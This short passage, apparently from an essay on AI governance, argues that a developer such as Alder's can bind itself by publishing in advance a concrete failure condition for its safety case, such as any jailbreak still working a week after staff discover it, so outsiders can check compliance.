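A company can limit its own discretion by recording, before it sees the results, what would make its safety case fail. Alder's developer could write that the case fails if any jailbreak keeps working for more than a week after staff discover it, and publish that condition before release. This small rule inside a general standard will need revising sooner than the standard. But an outsider who knew that a jailbreak still worked ten days after staff discovered it could show that the case had failed, without having to argue about what counts as "safe enough".
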